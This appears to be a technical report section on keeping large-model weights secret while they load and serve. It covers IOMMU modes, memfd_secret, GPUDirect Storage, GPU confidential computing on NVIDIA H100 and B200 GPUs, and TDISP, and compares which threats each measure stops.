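Removing a page from the direct map doesn't stop a device from reading it, because DMA bypasses the kernel's page tables. A drive or network card with malicious firmware can still try to read the page at its physical address, and whether it succeeds depends on the IOMMU. After loading, the weights are also in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service, and hiding host memory doesn't protect them there.

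### How the IOMMU limits devices

When the IOMMU is translating, each device has its own set of addresses, which cover only the pages a driver has mapped for it. An attempt to use any other address causes an IOMMU page fault, according to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*. The kernel logs the device and the address, as the Linux kernel documentation's *x86 IOMMU Support* shows, so an operator reading the logs might notice an attack.

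Miller and colleagues tell driver writers to map a buffer only for the duration of a transfer and to declare the transfer's direction. On some platforms, the hardware can then stop a device from writing to a buffer it should only read. This can keep the device from tampering with weights in that buffer, but not from stealing them.

A translating IOMMU and memfd_secret work well together. Drivers normally pin a process's pages before mapping them for a device, and the kernel refuses to pin hidden pages, so no device should have a mapping of one unless a faulty driver maps the wrong page. The IOMMU protects memory in whole pages, as *CAPIO* (2025), a paper on giving programs direct access to devices, points out. A device can therefore read a key that shares a page with its small buffer. Keeping the key in a memfd_secret page avoids this problem.

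Many servers don't run the IOMMU this way. In pass-through mode, it leaves the addresses that devices use unchanged. According to the kernel's help text, reproduced in LKDDB's *CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH*, this gives trusted devices "unrestricted access to memory". The mode lets devices bypass the IOMMU for speed, while VFIO keeps using translation to isolate devices assigned to guests, as described in the commit that added the option, Linux kernel's *Allow default domain type to be set on the kernel command line*. Despite its name, the mode therefore has little to do with giving a guest its own GPU.

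*[PATCH] iommu* describes two settings for IOMMU translation, strict and lazy. The IOMMU caches translations, as a processor does. In strict mode, the kernel clears the cached translation as soon as a driver unmaps a buffer. In lazy mode, the kernel clears it later, and until then the device may still be able to read the page. If the kernel has meanwhile given the page to a memfd_secret file, the device could read weights from it. Skipping TLB flushes leaves a similar gap, but exploiting that gap requires speculation, whereas a hostile device can read the page directly.

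Lazy and pass-through modes exist because updating the IOMMU's tables for every transfer is slow. Begunkov (2026), in *[PATCH v4 00/14] Add dmabuf read/write via io_uring*, quotes a storage benchmark by Anuj Gupta that shows the difference:

| IOMMU setting | Host memory a device can reach | Storage operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages mapped for it | 570,000 |
| Lazy | Those pages, and some that it used recently | 1.93 million |
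| Pass-through | All of it | 5.01 million |
| Off | All of it | Not tested |

GPU servers are especially likely to use the faster settings. AMD recommends pass-through mode for its Instinct accelerators. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode for direct transfers between a GPU and another device. An old NVIDIA installation guide told operators to turn the IOMMU off on machines other than NVIDIA's DGX servers.

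On a server set up like this, hidden pages are as exposed to devices as any others. A malicious network card that reads 50 GB/s could search 1 TiB of RAM in about 22 seconds, so an attacker wouldn't need to know in advance where the weights or the key were. An operator who relies on memfd_secret should check the IOMMU mode first.

### The copy in GPU memory

Under the earlier assumptions, each byte is in host memory for only about 17 seconds, even if the loader pins the whole 140 GB model. The copy in GPU memory, which is also plaintext, lasts until the operator stops the service or replaces the model. If that happens after 30 days, the weights will have been in GPU memory more than 150,000 times as long as in host memory, which gives a slow attacker more time to copy them.

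On an ordinary PCIe server, GPU memory is separate from host RAM and isn't normally in the kernel's direct map. The processor reaches it through a window of physical addresses called a base address register (BAR), which a driver can map into the kernel's address space. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, explains that unless the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, host administrators can freely read and change its memory through these windows, even if the GPU belongs to a virtual machine. Root on the host could therefore read the weights from a guest's GPU even if all of the guest's RAM were hidden from the host kernel.

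An attacker who has taken over the serving process can use CUDA to copy the weights back to host memory, which takes about three seconds at 50 GB/s. Erasing the staging buffer after the load doesn't prevent this, because the process has to keep control of the GPU to answer requests.

Other devices can use the window too. With GPUDirect RDMA, a network card or storage adapter reads and writes GPU memory by sending requests to BAR addresses, just as it accesses host memory. Normally, NVIDIA's driver pins the GPU memory and gives the other device's driver the addresses. Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises keeping the memory pinned after a transfer in case the program needs it again. A network card that loaded the weights may therefore still have access to them while the model runs.

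Malicious firmware might send requests to the GPU's memory window without going through any driver. How much it could reach depends on what the GPU has mapped there. According to NVIDIA, the window ranges from 256 MB on some old GPUs to 16 GB or more on others. The IOMMU may not help, because on Intel systems it doesn't translate the addresses in transfers between two devices, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

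### Reading from storage straight into the GPU

If a drive can write to GPU memory, the weights don't have to pass through host memory. NVIDIA offers this as GPUDirect Storage. According to NVIDIA's *Overview Guide*, the loader calls cuFileRead with a GPU address instead of calling read() with a host memory address. Kernel code translates the GPU address into one the drive can use, and the drive's DMA engine writes the data there. A network card can do the same with data from a remote store. On some servers, where the devices share a PCIe switch, the direct path has at least twice the peak bandwidth of the route through the processor.

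Reading a file directly from storage into GPU memory leaves no staging buffer to hide, but the CPU cannot decrypt the file on the way. An older edition of NVIDIA's *O_DIRECT Requirements Guide* rules out this direct path if the CPU has to transform the data, though it allows the GPU to do so. The current edition describes its requirements as still relevant.

File-system encryption causes the same conflict. IBM doesn't support GPUDirect Storage for encrypted files on Spectrum Scale, its file system for large clusters. NVIDIA's library instead copies such files to the GPU through a plaintext staging buffer in system memory, which GPUDirect Storage otherwise avoids.

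An operator could store the weights unencrypted and get the full benefit of the direct path, but anyone who stole the drive or the file would have the model. A self-encrypting drive protects against theft of the hardware, but not against someone who copies the file while the server is running.

The other choice is to decrypt on the GPU. The drive would write ciphertext into GPU memory, where a GPU program would decrypt each tensor and check it for tampering. CryptoTensors decrypts in software on the host, so someone would have to write a GPU version of that step.

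Decrypting on the GPU would also require sending it a key, so the loader could no longer keep every key in a hidden page, as it can when decrypting on the host. A small CUDA copy may leave the key in the driver's command buffer, where the loader can't reliably erase it. To limit this exposure, the loader could keep the master key hidden and send the GPU one tensor key at a time.

GPUDirect Storage can also fall back to host memory without alerting the loader, which keeps working. The library does this if the file system doesn't support direct transfers, a request isn't aligned to the right block size, or a transfer is too big for the GPU's BAR window, among other cases. The fallback is harmless when the file contains ciphertext, but an operator who stores plaintext weights needs to check the library's logs and statistics to be sure the weights never pass through RAM.

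### Direct reads in the Linux kernel

GPUDirect Storage used to depend on NVIDIA's own kernel module. Since CUDA 12.8, it can instead read from NVMe drives through P2PDMA, a standard Linux feature for transfers between PCIe devices. This requires an x86-64 server, a kernel with P2PDMA support (NVIDIA gives 6.2 or later on Ubuntu as an example) and version 570 or later of NVIDIA's open driver. Drives combined with RAID 0 also need a patch. P2PDMA also normally gives device memory kernel addresses, so it may make GPU memory readable to kernel code that previously had no address for it.

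Begunkov's patches would add a more general method. A program gets a dma-buf from a driver, such as a GPU's, and registers it with io_uring, a Linux interface for queuing reads and writes. Later read requests can put data from a drive straight into that buffer. The kernel sets up the drive's access to the buffer once, at registration, instead of for every request. In Gupta's benchmark, this raised the rate to 5.01 million operations per second in strict and lazy modes, the same as in pass-through mode.

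That benchmark used host memory, but the cover letter to the previous version, *[PATCH v3 00/10] Add dmabuf read/write via io_uring*, also reports tests of transfers between GPUs and NVMe drives. If those transfers are similarly fast, an operator could load weights directly from drive to GPU without giving every device access to all of RAM.

LWN.net's *Weekly Edition for May 14, 2026* (2026) reports a debate at a developers' summit over whether the gain justifies the added complexity. Jason Gunthorpe asked why pass-through mode wasn't good enough. Begunkov answered that people wanted to stop using it for security reasons, and Christoph Hellwig said that some sites insist on using the IOMMU. Gunthorpe also argued against leaving buffers mapped after an operation finishes. This concern is reasonable for weights, because the drive may keep its access to that part of GPU memory as long as the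 buffer stays registered. The loader should therefore unregister the buffer when the load ends.

The July 28, 2026 version was still a proposal. It supports only NVMe block devices, not files in a file system, so an operator would have to keep the weights on a raw drive or partition.

### GPU confidential computing

GPU confidential computing keeps the staging buffer but puts only ciphertext in it. The serving process runs in a confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP), whose memory is encrypted with a key the host doesn't have. Devices can't read the guest's private memory either. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's design, explains that the IOMMU blocks DMA to private pages, so data for a device has to go through pages that the guest shares with the host.

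Such a buffer of shared pages is known as a bounce buffer. For a network card or a drive, the guest can encrypt the data first and leave it encrypted, but a GPU has to compute on it. NVIDIA therefore built decryption into its GPUs, starting with the H100. Based on the account by Gu and colleagues, a load goes as follows:

1. The driver in the guest sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. Both sides derive keys from a shared secret, including 32 keys for the H100's copy engines, the hardware that moves data in and out of its memory.
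2. The guest asks the GPU for a signed report on its firmware. It checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA and compares the firmware measurements with values that NVIDIA publishes.
3. The loader gets the master key and decrypts a tensor into the guest's private memory.
4. The driver encrypts the tensor again, this time with a session key, and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer.
5. A copy engine reads the bounce buffer by DMA. It decrypts the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and stores it in a protected region of GPU memory.

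The processor produces a similar signed report on the software in the guest. A key broker can require both reports before it releases the master key, so an administrator can't get the key by replacing the loader.

The host kernel can still read the bounce buffer through its direct map, but it cannot decrypt the contents without the session key. Once the weights are on the GPU, a hardware firewall blocks the host from reading the protected region through the BAR windows.

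Loaders that pin their own memory need changes in confidential computing (CC) mode. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, this mode forbids cudaHostRegister because the GPU can't directly read the guest's isolated memory. Memory from cudaMallocHost works, but the driver still encrypts the data and sends it through a bounce buffer. The small pinned buffer is therefore no longer needed to keep plaintext away from the host. The guest's kernel can still read the weights, and memfd_secret remains useful in the guest for protecting the master key.

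### How well the H100 protects transfers

NVIDIA keeps most of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to work out how it behaves by modifying the open parts of the driver and recording what it did. They tested an H100 with AMD processors.

Researchers tested the firewall that restricts host access to an NVIDIA GPU's control registers in confidential mode. They read the 16 MB of addresses for those registers, as an attacker on the host could. About 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. The researchers couldn't determine what most of those fields were for, and asked NVIDIA to explain why the fields had to stay readable.

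They also traced six kinds of transfer between the guest and the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves much of their metadata in plaintext, so the host can see when commands run. The host could also change some of this metadata and cause the GPU to skip or repeat a command. The time a transfer takes may reveal its size. These leaks matter little for the secrecy of weights, particularly since formats like CryptoTensors leave tensor shapes readable.

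The gap in the study matters more, because it affects the path that most loaders use for weights. The closed CUDA library handles these ordinary copies, and the researchers couldn't confirm how well it protects them. They found no leak, but an operator has to rely on NVIDIA's description of that protection.

### The overhead on current GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each test with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks and hardware. They did not measure security. Both work at Confidential.ai.

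Loading slows down the most under confidential computing. One processor core does all the encryption for each GPU, which limits copies to about 10 GB/s. Using more threads reduced the speed, which fell to 5.4 GB/s with 16 threads. The paper also reports 3.5 GB/s with confidential computing and 51.6 GB/s without it, but doesn't explain why the 3.5 GB/s figure is lower than the 10 GB/s limit.

Copying the 140 GB model to a single GPU with enough memory would take 2.7 seconds at the normal speed, 14 seconds at 10 GB/s and 40 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Splitting the model across GPUs shortens the copy because each GPU has its own session. Four GPUs could load 35 GB each in 3.5 seconds at 10 GB/s per GPU, if the rest of the loader kept up.

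After that, the weights stay in GPU memory and the slow link matters much less. With suitable software, Asad and Grunseid found that serving was about 1% to 3% slower:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Serving on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU, with unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
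| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large slowdown in the fourth row comes from how the serving software reads each new token back from the GPU. Normally the software copies a token while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode the copy has to finish first, so the GPU waits. The patches move this copy to a separate thread. With several GPUs, most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between them, and how large it is depends on the workload. With eight GPUs and short answers of 256 tokens, it reached about 14%.

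These results support using confidential computing more strongly for a model that stays loaded for days than for a service that often swaps models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that found faster model swapping without confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time to start the virtual machine and check the signed reports, which would add to every cold start.

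### Removing the bounce buffer with TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that lets a guest accept a device into its protected area. AMD calls its version Trusted I/O. The device first proves its identity to the guest, and the guest checks the device's firmware. Hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. Once the guest accepts the device, the IOMMU lets the device read and write the guest's private memory by DMA.

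The GPU could then fetch plaintext weights directly from the loader's buffer. The driver would no longer have to encrypt them or copy them to shared pages, which should remove the limit of one processor core per GPU. None of the measurements above shows how much faster loading would be.

TDISP support was still limited in 2026. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes Trusted I/O as a feature of current AMD processors, but the device and the guest's software must also support it. In October 2026, *CVM-Store*, a paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". Gu and colleagues couldn't use Trusted I/O on their H100 server, and Asad and Grunseid's B200 server still used bounce buffers. An operator planning to rely on TDISP should confirm that the exact combination of processor, GPU and driver supports it.

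TDISP also gives the GPU more access to the guest's memory. A bounce buffer limits the GPU to the data the driver sends, but under TDISP, flawed or malicious GPU firmware might be able to read other private memory, including the page with the master key. As *CAPIO* notes, AMD's design assigns devices to entire virtual machines, not to single processes, so it doesn't separate the serving process from other programs in the same guest.

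### Attackers and trust

The options differ most in how they handle attackers who never use the host kernel's direct map. The table assumes that the operator turns on only the measure in each column:

| Attack | Hidden pages | Translating IOMMU | Direct transfer with decryption on the GPU | GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious drive or network card reads host RAM | Unaffected | Stopped, except for pages mapped for it | Finds no plaintext weights, but may find keys | Stopped |
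| Someone records traffic on the PCIe link to the GPU | Unaffected | Unaffected | Gets ciphertext, and any keys sent to the GPU | Gets ciphertext |
| Host administrator reads GPU memory | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stopped |
| Bug in the host kernel exposes RAM | Stopped for the hidden pages | Unaffected | Finds no plaintext weights, but may find keys | Stopped |

Recording PCIe traffic requires access to the hardware, but Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by observing memory and PCIe traffic.

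An operator who uses the IOMMU must trust the host kernel and its drivers, which decide what memory each device may access. With direct transfers, the operator must also trust the drive or network card, which can write to GPU memory, and the GPU program that decrypts the weights. Neither option offers much protection from an administrator with root access.

With confidential computing, the model's operator has to trust the host's administrators and kernel only to keep the service running. This makes it the only one of these options suited to a rented server whose owner might try to copy the weights. But the operator has to trust the processor's maker and NVIDIA, including closed firmware that outsiders can't fully inspect. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, so the operator depends on prompt updates, and the key broker should refuse machines that don't have them.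 NVIDIA's design isn't meant to stop someone who opens the GPU package and probes the chip.

All software inside the guest has to be trusted too. An attacker who takes over the serving process can read the weights from the GPU as its owner would. The GPU encrypts the weights before sending them across the PCIe link, but the driver in the guest decrypts them, so the attacker receives plaintext.
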